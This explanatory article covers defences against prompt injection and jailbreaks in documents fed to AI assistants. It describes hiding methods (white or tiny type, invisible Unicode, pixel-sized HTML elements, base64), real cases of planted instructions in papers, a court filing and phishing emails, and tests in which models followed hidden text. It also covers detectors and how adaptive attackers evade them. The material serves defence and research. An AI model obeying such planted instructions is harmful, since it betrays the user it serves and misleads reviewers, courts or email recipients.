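# Filtering documents and accumulated context for jailbreaks and injected instructions

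## What is being filtered, and why a model needs it

People give AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a lot of text they did not write themselves, including contracts, emails, web pages and scientific papers. Some of that text contains instructions aimed at the assistant. For example, someone writing a document may add a sentence telling any AI that reads it to praise the document or send private data somewhere. Users also sometimes paste in text written to get an assistant past its safety rules. A filter is a program that inspects such text before the model acts on it. Models need filters because, given how they take in text, they do not reliably tell a command from a passage that merely contains one.

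### One stream of tokens

The language model behind an assistant reads text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Before each reply, the surrounding software joins several pieces of text into one long sequence. The developer's rules usually come first (the "system prompt", which might forbid certain subjects or fix the format of answers), followed by the user's request and then the document. This sequence is the model's context window, which is all the text it has available when it produces its next word. Its length is measured in tokens. Many assistants also add accumulated context, meaning the earlier turns, files, summaries and stored memory that the system has gathered for one user over time. Untrusted content is any text in the window that neither the developer nor the user wrote as an instruction.

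Developers use role tags to label each part of the text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, such as a web search. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and a model learns what to make of them only from training. Nothing in its architecture forces it to follow instructions under one tag and treat the text under another only as information. Willison (2025) points out in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, that any difference between instructions and other text is flattened into a list of integers.

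Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect the way a model represents text. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads). They trained the probes on identical passages under different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they took 200 real conversations, wrapped the users' messages in the tag for tool output, and ran the probes. Across four models, the probes gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%. The models represented text that sounded like a user's request as user text, largely regardless of its tag. This seems to affect behaviour too. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model represented the command least strongly as user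 text, and 70% when it did so most strongly. The probed models were of moderate size, 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest systems may differ.

Software engineers have already solved a similar problem, SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL where a name should go, and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's input separately. The database settles the command's structure before filling the slot, so the input cannot become part of the command.

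A language model has no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks misleads engineers into expecting a similar fix. He writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Detection, special training and marking untrusted passages all try to add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that lacks one, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. He prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", adapting the security term "confused deputy", which means a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them.

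Training models to ignore every instruction in a document would make them fail at many useful tasks, such as installing a program by following its manual. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 78 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found that existing defences and benchmarks mostly overlook tasks that require following instructions in a document. They also found that many defences appear effective on the benchmarks partly because they suppress what the agent reads during a task.

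### Papers, a lawsuit and a phishing email

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for research papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for phrases typical of such instructions and found 18 papers that contained them in white or microscopic type. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three specified the whole review, including the trivial weaknesses to mention. Eighteen is a lower bound, since an author can include the instructions in the version sent to a conference's reviewers and remove them before posting the paper publicly.

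Whether such sentences work depends on the system and on the request. Lin cites earlier research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own trial the hidden text changed nothing when the user had asked for critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the weaknesses reported, across several review systems. It also describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. A filter for instructions could not have helped there, because there was no instruction to find.

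Some people defended the hidden sentences as traps for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a real trap would ask for something of no use to the author, such as a review of a different paper. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called hidden prompts that seek a good review an attempt to subvert peer review, but accepted prompts meant to detect AI use. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the organisers later set such a trap themselves, marking the submitted PDFs with hidden instructions that would subtly influence any review a language model wrote. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the conference rejected just under 500 papers over violations of its policy on AI in reviewing.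 A hidden instruction in a conference paper therefore doesn't prove that the paper's author did anything wrong. Judging it requires knowing its provenance, the record of where the text came from and who wrote it.

In the summer of 2026, a Connecticut court found instructions to AI models hidden in filings in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. The plaintiff, who represented himself, had added lines of white 3-point type telling any AI model to produce output that agreed with his filings. No software caught the text, but someone at the court noticed extra white space on the page, according to Koebler (2026) in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*. The plaintiff called the text an audit of the court's systems and kept hiding messages in new filings after the court warned him. On August 6, Judge Walter Spader Jr. withdrew the plaintiff's permission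 to file electronically. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe this as apparently the first US decision to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court.

The hidden text affected no ruling because the court does not use AI to review filings, but the judge still punished the attempt. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes a passage of the decision that is relevant to filtering in general. The state's rules on AI in court address unreliable output, such as citations made up by a model. The judge observed that a duty to check the output does not cover a litigant who tampers with the input.

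The third case involves ordinary crime. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing message aimed at both a person and the AI assistant that summarizes their inbox. The message gave the person a password-protected attachment and its password, and it contained hidden text that could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add a fake priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The three cases show that people try to manipulate AI systems with hidden text, but none documents a real decision that the text changed. The controlled studies of AI reviewing show that such manipulation can work.

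Suppose an author submits a paper of about 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words, including appendices) to a conference where reviewers may use AI. A reviewer uploads it to an assistant and asks for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The author has hidden a sentence in the middle of the paper, in white type, asking any AI reviewer for a favourable report. If that sentence is 30 tokens long, it makes up 0.15% of the paper.

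### Who is attacking whom

That sentence is an injected instruction, a command from a third party contained in a document. The attack is called a prompt injection, and it makes a model follow the third party's instruction instead of the user's. The reviewer is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A jailbreak is input with which a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as helping to make a weapon.

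Researchers use these terms more loosely than this. Wang and colleagues call prompt injection "direct" when the malicious text comes from the user and "indirect" when it is in outside material. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and only indirect injection matters for documents.

This distinction matters to anyone buying or building a filter. Willison warned in March 2024 that a product trained on jailbreaks may block a sentimental story designed to extract a recipe for napalm, but let through a plain sentence asking the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The same sentence can be a legitimate request from the mailbox's owner or attempted theft in a stranger's email. A filter for injected instructions therefore depends on knowing where the text came from. A filter for jailbreaks mostly does not, since a jailbreak can often be recognized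 by its phrasing or by what it asks for.

Jailbreaks and injected instructions overlap. Developers write many of their safety rules into the system prompt, where other text in the context window can override them. Willison acknowledges that some jailbreaking techniques also break a model's defences against injection.

Role tags are even less reliable when users paste text. If the reviewer copies all the PDF's text into the chat box instead of uploading the file, the white sentence comes along unnoticed. The software then labels the whole message as the user's, even though the reviewer didn't write that sentence.

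People may paste the same jailbreak text from a forum for different reasons. One person pastes it to use it. A teacher who found it on a pupil's laptop pastes it to ask what it is for. A third person pastes a long forum thread to get a summary, without knowing the text is in it. A good assistant would refuse the first, explain the text to the second, and summarize the thread for the third without obeying anything in it. But the jailbreak text is identical in all three cases, so a filter that scores only that text has to give them the same score. The surrounding request helps to distinguish these people, though not always, because someone with bad intentions can also claim to be curious. Screening users' own attempts therefore partly means guessing their purpose.

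### Where the filter sits

Before a file reaches the model, software converts it to plain text, which may make white or tiny type look like any other sentence. A detector then decides whether the text contains a jailbreak or an injected instruction. The detector may be a list of suspicious phrases, a small trained classifier or another language model. Many detectors produce a score and flag an input if its score is above a threshold. A long text often has to be split into segments, which the detector receives one at a time.

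The filter then returns one of four verdicts:

- Pass: the text goes on to the model unchanged.
- Flag: the text goes on, with a warning to the user, the model or a human moderator.
- Remove: a sanitizer, a program or model that cuts or rewrites suspect passages, passes on the rest.
- Block: the model never receives the text.

Removal looks best for the planted sentence, since the model loses only 30 of its 20,000 tokens. Blocking would deprive the reviewer of the entire paper because of a sentence somebody else wrote. Flagging would leave her to decide what to do about the sentence, which a conference might well want to know about. Removal does risk cutting the wrong passage.

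Filtering is one of several defences. Wang and colleagues sort defences into those that work on the text, those that change the model, and those that restrict what the system may do afterwards. David C emphasises restrictions most, specifically ordinary non-AI checks, which can hold even after an attack has fooled the model. This is persuasive for an email assistant, because if every payment needs a person's approval, a forged request in an invoice stops at the approver.

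Forbidding actions helps much less with the paper. The attacker wanted only a favourable review, which is text, so there is no later action to forbid. Either something catches the sentence before the model reads it, or the model has to withstand it unaided, or a person has to read the paper closely enough to notice that the review is too kind, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. David C is still wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, and of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

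### Counting the mistakes

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system, filter and model together, so an attack that the detector misses still fails if the model ignores it.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 100 of which contain a planted sentence. The filter removes every planted sentence it flags, and the model follows four in ten of those the filter misses.

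| Measure | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 99 of 9,900 harmless papers (1%) | 99 of 9,900 (1%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 100 attacks (10%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Attack success rate | 4 of 100 attacks (4%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Without a filter, 40 of the 100 attacks would succeed, so the filter helps a lot against fixed attacks. But 99 of the 189 papers it flags are harmless, even with a false positive rate of only 1%, because harmless papers far outnumber attacks. If only 10 of the 10,000 papers contained attacks, the filter would flag about 100 harmless papers and 9 attacks. Raising the threshold would flag fewer harmless papers but let more attacks through.

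An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to fit it. An attacker who can run the same detector can reword a sentence until it passes, and the detector's published error rate doesn't measure how long that takes. The jump from 10% to 80% in the table is plausible. Willison summarizes an October 2025 test in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Against the four that were filtering models, fixed attacks succeeded between 0% and 26% of the time, while attacks that an automated search had adapted to the defence succeeded between 71% and 94% of the time.

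## Turning a file into text, and finding what a person cannot see

A detector can score only the text it receives, and for an uploaded file, another program has usually extracted that text. The program may include words that a person looking at the page would not see, and miss words that they would. It also tends to discard the formatting that would show which of the extracted words are visible.

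### From file to text

A PDF consists mostly of instructions for drawing characters on the page in a given font, size and colour. A viewer follows them to display the page. A text extractor works out the structure of the same file but draws nothing. It collects the character codes, looks up the letter each one stands for, and puts the text in an estimated reading order. It usually ignores colour and size, so it extracts the white sentence in the reviewer's paper like any other, as it would have extracted the white type in the Connecticut court filing.

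A PDF's table for looking up letters exists so that people can search and copy text, and the PDF standard doesn't require it to match the shapes on the page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, catalogued 25 ways in which extracted text can differ from the displayed page. Some hide text, while others change the reading order or make a visible word come out as a different one. They tried all 25 on seven commercial AI services. Depending on the service, 12 to 21 of the 25 got the wrong text into an answer at least once in ten tries.

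*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small test of the same gap, published in November. Howard made two PDFs of an algebra quiz that looked identical, with five questions and an optional challenge, but one also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem. Howard asked Claude and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) to prepare a complete answer sheet for each file. Both solved the sixth problem in the file that contained it and remarked that it wasn't on the printed page. They did not act on other hidden requests, such as one to name their provider and version. Howard ran each assistant only once per file, so the test gives no failure rate. The hidden problem would be hard for a filter to detect, because an algebra problem in an algebra quiz contains no attack wording.

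A web page arrives as HTML, a text file in which tags mark headings, links and images, and style rules control the page's appearance. Many extractors keep the text between the tags and ignore the style rules. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, an October post, Saxton (2026) tested such an extractor on a fake council page about bin collections that contained six planted instructions to AI assistants. The extractor left out the one in an HTML comment (a note in the source that browsers never display) and the one in an image's alternative text, which screen readers speak to blind users. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text. Three of these were invisible to a human visitor: a block with its display switched off, white text on white, and an element one pixel in size. The fourth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants.

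Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, including through an agent that could write files and send email. Each time, the model answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted and didn't follow them. Saxton was pleased but doesn't rely on this result, because the next page will have different wording.

Hidden instructions on real websites use similar methods. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counted 851 instructions in elements no more than a pixel wide or high, and 281 hidden by style rules that turn display off. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) adds two more hiding places, screen-reader labels and the description in a page's metadata (information about a file stored alongside its contents).

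Extractors sometimes keep hidden comments. On GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, AI agents usually receive the raw source of a discussion, including its hidden comments. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub posts and found 43 hidden attacks on other people's agents. They replayed the attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After they deleted the comments, no model carried out any. But deleting comments also removes legitimate messages that projects use to coordinate their own agents, which made up 1,519 of the 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI.

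Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are compressed bundles of smaller files that hold the text, styles, notes and metadata separately, so an extractor has to choose which parts to read. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tested ten widely used extractors and found 19 places where at least one of them picked up text a person would not see, such as hidden slides, and 12 where an extractor dropped visible text, such as footers. In one test document, a pump manual, the maximum safe pressure was in the footer, and a summary made from the body text alone left it out. A spreadsheet cell can also store 1,000,000 but display $1,000, and most extractors return the stored number.

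Li built five attacks on these differences, none containing an instruction, and tested them on eight chat assistants and coding agents. The attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials. Claude Code was wrong less often than Claude's chat assistant (24% of its trials versus 80%), apparently because it unpacked the files and inspected their parts.

A photograph or screenshot contains only pixels, so either optical character recognition (OCR) turns the visible letters into text or the model processes the image directly. Scanned PDFs often contain both pixels and text, because scanning software adds an invisible layer of recognised text behind each image so that people can search it.

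### Invisible and look-alike characters

The extracted text can still contain characters that a person can't see or tell apart. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many characters that look alike and some that are invisible. Normalisation makes text more uniform before a detector scores it. It usually takes several steps, most of which can damage legitimate text.

| Step | What it removes | What it can damage |
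|---|---|---|
| Compatibility normalisation (a Unicode form called NFKC) | Styled versions of ordinary characters, such as full-width letters | Meaning that depends on the style: 10⁵ becomes 105 |
| Deleting zero-width characters | Invisible characters that break up a word or encode a message | Persian spelling, some Indian scripts, combined emoji |
| Deleting tag characters | Invisible counterparts of ordinary keyboard characters | The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
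| Folding look-alike letters | Cyrillic or Greek letters posing as Latin ones | Real Russian and Greek words |
| Decoding | Encodings such as base64, which writes any data as plain letters and digits | Embedded pictures and keys, if the decoded version replaces the original |

Compatibility normalisation doesn't change zero-width characters, tag characters or Cyrillic letters, so it can't replace the other steps. It can also cause false positives in later steps. For example, it turns the micro sign in "µm" into a Greek letter, so a later check for words that mix alphabets would flag "µm".

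*enclawed* (2026), which describes a security layer for personal AI assistants, lists a cleaning step that deletes zero-width joiners and non-joiners. This can damage ordinary text. Many Persian verbs need a non-joiner after the prefix to stop two letters from connecting, and without it a Persian speaker would find words running together. A family emoji is often several people held together by joiners, and deleting these leaves a row of separate figures.

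*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow instructions written in invisible characters. Graves hid instructions in trivia questions and put them to five OpenAI and Anthropic models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2. Without tools or hints, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. This rose to as much as 11% when they could run code, and to 100% in some combinations when they were also given decoding instructions. Someone who controls only a document can't normally put decoding instructions in the system prompt, so the risk from a document alone looks small, though it is greater for agents that run code. Graves recommends looking for the particular patterns that encode messages and leaving other zero-width characters alone, which seems right because deleting them all gains little.

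Encoded passages are harder to handle. Base64 looks like random characters to a person, and a detector that doesn't decode it may also miss what it says. A filter can decode such strings and score the result, but one encoding can contain another, so the filter needs a limit on how many layers it decodes. It's safer to decode a copy for the detector and leave the original document unchanged. Attackers also use other disguises against trained detectors.

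Cleaning a file can also destroy evidence. A message written in invisible characters is a good reason to suspect an invoice, whatever the message says. If a program silently deletes those characters, the detector receives an invoice with no trace of them. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised version and logging whatever normalisation removed. It also recommends that the filter and the model split text into tokens in the same way, so that the filter doesn't miss characters that the model reads.

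### Comparing the page with its text

Converting a PDF to plain text loses evidence in the same way. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue that detectors should examine a PDF before conversion, while positions, colours and drawing modes are still available. Their detector, which combines these with the text, classified 95.9% of files correctly in a test that paired each injected PDF with a harmless twin. The files were all computer-generated single pages, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim the result carries over to real documents.

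Another approach compares the extracted text with what a person would see, so it doesn't need a separate rule for every hiding trick. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) does this for PDFs and web pages. It extracts the text in blocks, records where each block sits on the page, and looks for passages that resemble a short list of typical commands, such as requests for a positive review. For each suspicious block, it renders that part of the page as an image and reads the image with OCR. If the suspicious words are missing from the OCR output, the tool reports them as hidden.

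Murray's tool found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that Murray collected. On 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, it raised three alarms, all false. OCR had failed on non-English letters in two cases and on deliberately tiny type in the third. The tool averaged 68 seconds per paper. Because OCR can read off-white letters on a white page that a person would miss, the tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

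The tool raises few false alarms partly because it ignores hidden text that doesn't resemble the typical commands on its list. It would probably have ignored Howard's sixth problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) needed a broader method for *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of these contained no instruction, only additions such as extra skills and invented experience.

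One of their two detectors gives page images and the extracted text to a vision-language model, which can read both, and asks which text is missing from the images. They estimate from manual checks that 92.7% of its flags were correct. In many of the incorrect ones, the model hallucinated that visible text was hidden. The other detector applies rules about size, colour and contrast, then asks a language model about any suspicious excerpt. About 86% of its flags were correct, and the incorrect ones included decorative text and fragments of watermarks. It cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, against 1.3 cents for the first detector, which also tended to time out on résumés of more than 20 pages.

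Flagging all hidden text would raise too many false alarms, because much of it is there for good reasons, such as alternative text for blind readers. Li found speaker notes in 71% of a sample of presentations, and hidden text in 7% of Word files. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in 4.9 million of the GitHub posts they scanned, and 43 of those posts were attacks. All the text in a searchable scan is invisible, so a rule against invisible type would flag every page. For scans, it works better to compare the hidden text with the words in the picture, because the two mostly match. But if the original scanning software misread a smudged page, they will differ and an innocent document will look suspicious.

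Li's own defence, Prism, mostly avoids OCR by applying an office file's display rules directly to work out what a person would see. In a test, it flagged five of 193 harmless files (2.6%). Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 gaps. It takes under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering and OCR take over 20 seconds. But it flagged 6.8% of papers for unusual font data. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these by hand and found all 30 harmless. The font data came mostly from typesetting software that many scientists use.

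In Liu and Ming's tests, Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 gaps in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, as it would if it were reading images of the pages. When Liu and Ming padded the document to 120 pages, 21 of the 25 worked, and the user saw no sign of a change. They suspect that the service switches to text extraction for long documents, perhaps because extraction takes less computation than rendering.

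One of Li's slides reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", but several extractors return the words in the opposite order. Murray's method looks for missing words, so it would not catch this. Even a perfect comparison would miss a visible instruction, because it finds only differences. If the conference paper's request for a favourable review were printed in ordinary black type on page 31, the comparison would not flag it. The reviewer could read it there, but a reviewer who has handed the paper to an assistant may never get to page 31.

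### ResumeShield

Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, combined several of these steps in an open-source filter for résumés, released in September. The sanitizer has four stages:

1. Keep only the text that a browser would display.
2. Delete invisible characters and fold look-alike letters into Latin ones.
3. Redact phrases that match a list of typical commands.
4. Wrap the remaining text in markers, and tell the model in the trusted prompt that everything between them is data.

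A separate detector looks for hidden elements, odd characters and typical commands. Barach tested the system on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained an injected instruction. Eight of the nine injection techniques hid or disguised the instruction, and the ninth left it in plain view. Half the instructions used familiar wording, and half used paraphrases meant to get past the filter. The detector flagged 68 of the 72 (a recall of 0.944) and none of the clean résumés (a precision of 1.000).

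All four misses were paraphrased instructions in plain view. Barach calls this a "concealment dilemma" because hiding an instruction exposes it to the detector, while leaving it visible risks a human reading it. This argument is persuasive for a one-page résumé that a recruiter will probably open, but less so for a long report.

The sanitizer's first three stages did worse than the detector, leaving 12 of the 72 attacks effective (16.7%). Judging by Barach's figures, only four of these were the visible paraphrases that the detector had missed. In the other eight, the detector had flagged invisible characters or look-alike letters, but the sanitizer cleaned them up and passed on a readable command that wasn't on its list. A system that uses both should therefore act on the detector's warning even when the cleaned text looks harmless.

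With the markers added, no attack succeeded. But Barach tested this on a simulated screener programmed to obey only commands outside the markers, so this result follows from the design. Barach acknowledges this and expects the markers to work only partly on real models. The test résumés averaged only 462 characters, and the first version doesn't handle PDF or Word files.

### Instructions inside images

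Reading pages as images removes white text, but an image can also contain instructions. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested images designed to make a model follow the text inside them. Without defences, the images succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The defences included warning the model that text in images carries no authority and supplying an OCR transcript alongside the image. None brought the success rate close to zero for all three models, even though the images had not been adapted to the defences.

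OCR lets an ordinary text detector inspect an image, provided that OCR picks up the same words as the model. Attackers can make text fainter to hide it from people, but *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) found that this can also make the model less likely to read and follow it. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) studies instructions inserted into video as a short clip of text and into audio as synthetic speech. A text filter could likewise check these only after transcription.

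Images can also serve as a defence. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes turning untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, while keeping the user's request as text. The reasoning is that models learn to follow instructions mainly from written examples, so they should be less likely to obey a command in a picture. In tests on ten models, attacks succeeded substantially less often with this defence. It may work less well against images designed to make models obey them, like those in *Repeat-After-Me*. Li estimates that reading a document as images costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting its text.

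## Classifiers trained to recognise attack text

A filter has to examine the wording of a document to catch an instruction visible on the page. The simplest filters look for known phrases, or for strings of characters that nobody would normally write. Most current detectors are small neural networks that developers train on thousands of attacks and harmless texts. Developers often report accuracy above 95%, but the same detectors can do far worse on text that differs from their training data.

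### Keyword rules and perplexity

A keyword filter checks text against a list of patterns. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) built one whose scores are easy to check by hand. A command to ignore earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, an imitation of a system or developer message adds 3.1, and a request to encode or disguise text adds 2.8. Some combinations add more, and signs that the text only discusses attacks can subtract a point or so. One of their example prompts tells the model to discard its instructions and print a secret word in base64. It scores 3.6 for the override, 2.8 for the encoding and 2.0 for the combination, or 8.4 in total.

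Another example is a request for the next steps in taking over a computer with a known exploit and hiding the evidence. It scores only 0.9, which comes from its subject, because it contains no attempt to override anything. The sentence planted in the reviewer's paper would score zero, since a polite request for a favourable report matches none of the patterns.

In 2023 researchers found that an automated search could produce nonsensical strings that, when added to the end of a forbidden request, made models comply. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that conventional keyword filters also struggle with these strings. But nonsensical text is improbable, and a language model can measure how improbable it is.

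The measure is perplexity (PPL). A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the definition is:

log PPL = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A text's perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1 in 5,000. The filter blocks a text whose perplexity is above a threshold. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, sets the threshold just high enough to let every unaltered prompt through.

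Averaging perplexity over a whole text can hide a short attack. Suppose an email of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 20, and someone replaces 20 of the tokens with gibberish of perplexity 5,000. The perplexity of the whole email rises only to about 22. A windowed filter averages over short stretches instead, so the stretch with the gibberish stands out.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions, which caught every gibberish attack but passed every prompt in a set of harmful requests written in plain English. They also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, which probably explains such false alarms. Attackers can also adapt. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with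 the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity filter perfectly separated gibberish attacks from natural prompts, but once the search for attacks took perplexity into account, it produced strings with much lower perplexity than the natural prompts.

A fluent attack passes both kinds of filter without any such effort. The sentence in the reviewer's paper uses common words in a normal order and contains no listed phrase. The paper's equations would probably score higher on a perplexity filter than that sentence would.

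### From text to a score

To recognise fluent attacks, a detector has to learn from examples. The usual starting point is an encoder, a neural network that reads a whole text and turns it into numbers without writing anything. Many detectors use DeBERTa, an encoder from Microsoft. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, a November study, trained one that works as follows:

1. Software splits the text into tokens, puts a special marker in front, and cuts off anything beyond a limit, here 256 tokens.
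2. The encoder computes a list of numbers for each token, taking the other tokens into account. The marker's list represents the text as a whole.
3. A final layer turns that list into two scores, z₀ for "benign" and z₁ for "malicious".
4. A formula called softmax converts the scores into a probability of attack, p = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁).
5. If p is above the threshold, the detector flags the text.

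With scores of −1 for benign and 2 for malicious, the probability p of the malicious label is about 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 would flag this text, and a threshold of 0.99 would pass it. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to give each example's correct label a higher probability.

The network learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, including accidental differences. If every attack in the training data comes at the end of a prompt and contains the word "ignore", the network may learn to detect only those two features. Akhi wrote a dataset of 5,441 prompts to prevent this. Most consist of a task, such as summarising, and a short quoted document. Akhi inserted harmless and malicious instructions both inside the document and after it, and labelled each by its intent. A request to correct a due date is harmless, and a request to reveal the system prompt is malicious wherever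 it appears. Other harmless prompts contain typical attack words, such as a question about ignoring spaces in a programming language.

Akhi then tested the detector on a random tenth of the training material, and it classified every prompt correctly. For a second test, Akhi kept three types of attack out of the training data: encoded or otherwise disguised text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that labelling every prompt malicious would have scored. Adding 24 examples of disguised and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy on the affected part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger model nor more data of the old kinds made a comparable difference. A detector of this sort can learn a new disguise quickly, but only after someone has noticed it.

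### Hits and false alarms

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

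A busy service can't use most of that curve, because when attacks are rare, as in the conference example, even a 1% false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Average accuracy doesn't help in choosing a detector either. If one request in 10,000 contains an attack, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) first choose a false positive rate, such as 0.1%. They then score a set of labelled texts, find the threshold that flags that share of the harmless ones, and count how many attacks score above it. They test existing detectors this way alongside their own, also called PromptShield.

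| Detector | Parameters | AUC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 184 million | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, version 1 | 279 million | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 184 million | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptShield on DeBERTa | 184 million | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

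Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, has a higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 2.9% of harmless texts and caught 22.8% of attacks. To reduce this false positive rate to 1%, Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, because the detector gave many harmless texts scores close to 1.

PromptShield's lead is probably smaller in practice than the table suggests. Its training and test attacks use different source texts and linking phrases, but many follow the same four templates, which the other detectors may not have seen in training. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, and write that they should have used a separate set. Still, both versions of PromptShield had the same training data, so the large gap between them suggests that the base model matters. Size isn't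 the only factor, because a model of 223 million parameters with a different design caught 70.7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

### What counts as an attack

PromptShield, Protect AI's detector and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are all described as detecting prompt injection, but they are designed to detect different things. PromptShield is designed to detect a second task in the material an application passes to a model. Jacob and colleagues made many of their examples by taking a prompt such as "summarise this passage" and adding another command to the end of the passage. They labelled everything people type directly to a chatbot as benign because they considered users unlikely to attack themselves. PromptShield is therefore not supposed to flag a user's jailbreak, but it should catch something like the request for a favourable review.

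Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector with 184 million parameters that handles only English and doesn't detect jailbreaks. Protect AI reports 99.93% accuracy on its own evaluation data and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training. The precision and recall reported for those 20,000 prompts imply that the detector flagged about 9% of the harmless ones.

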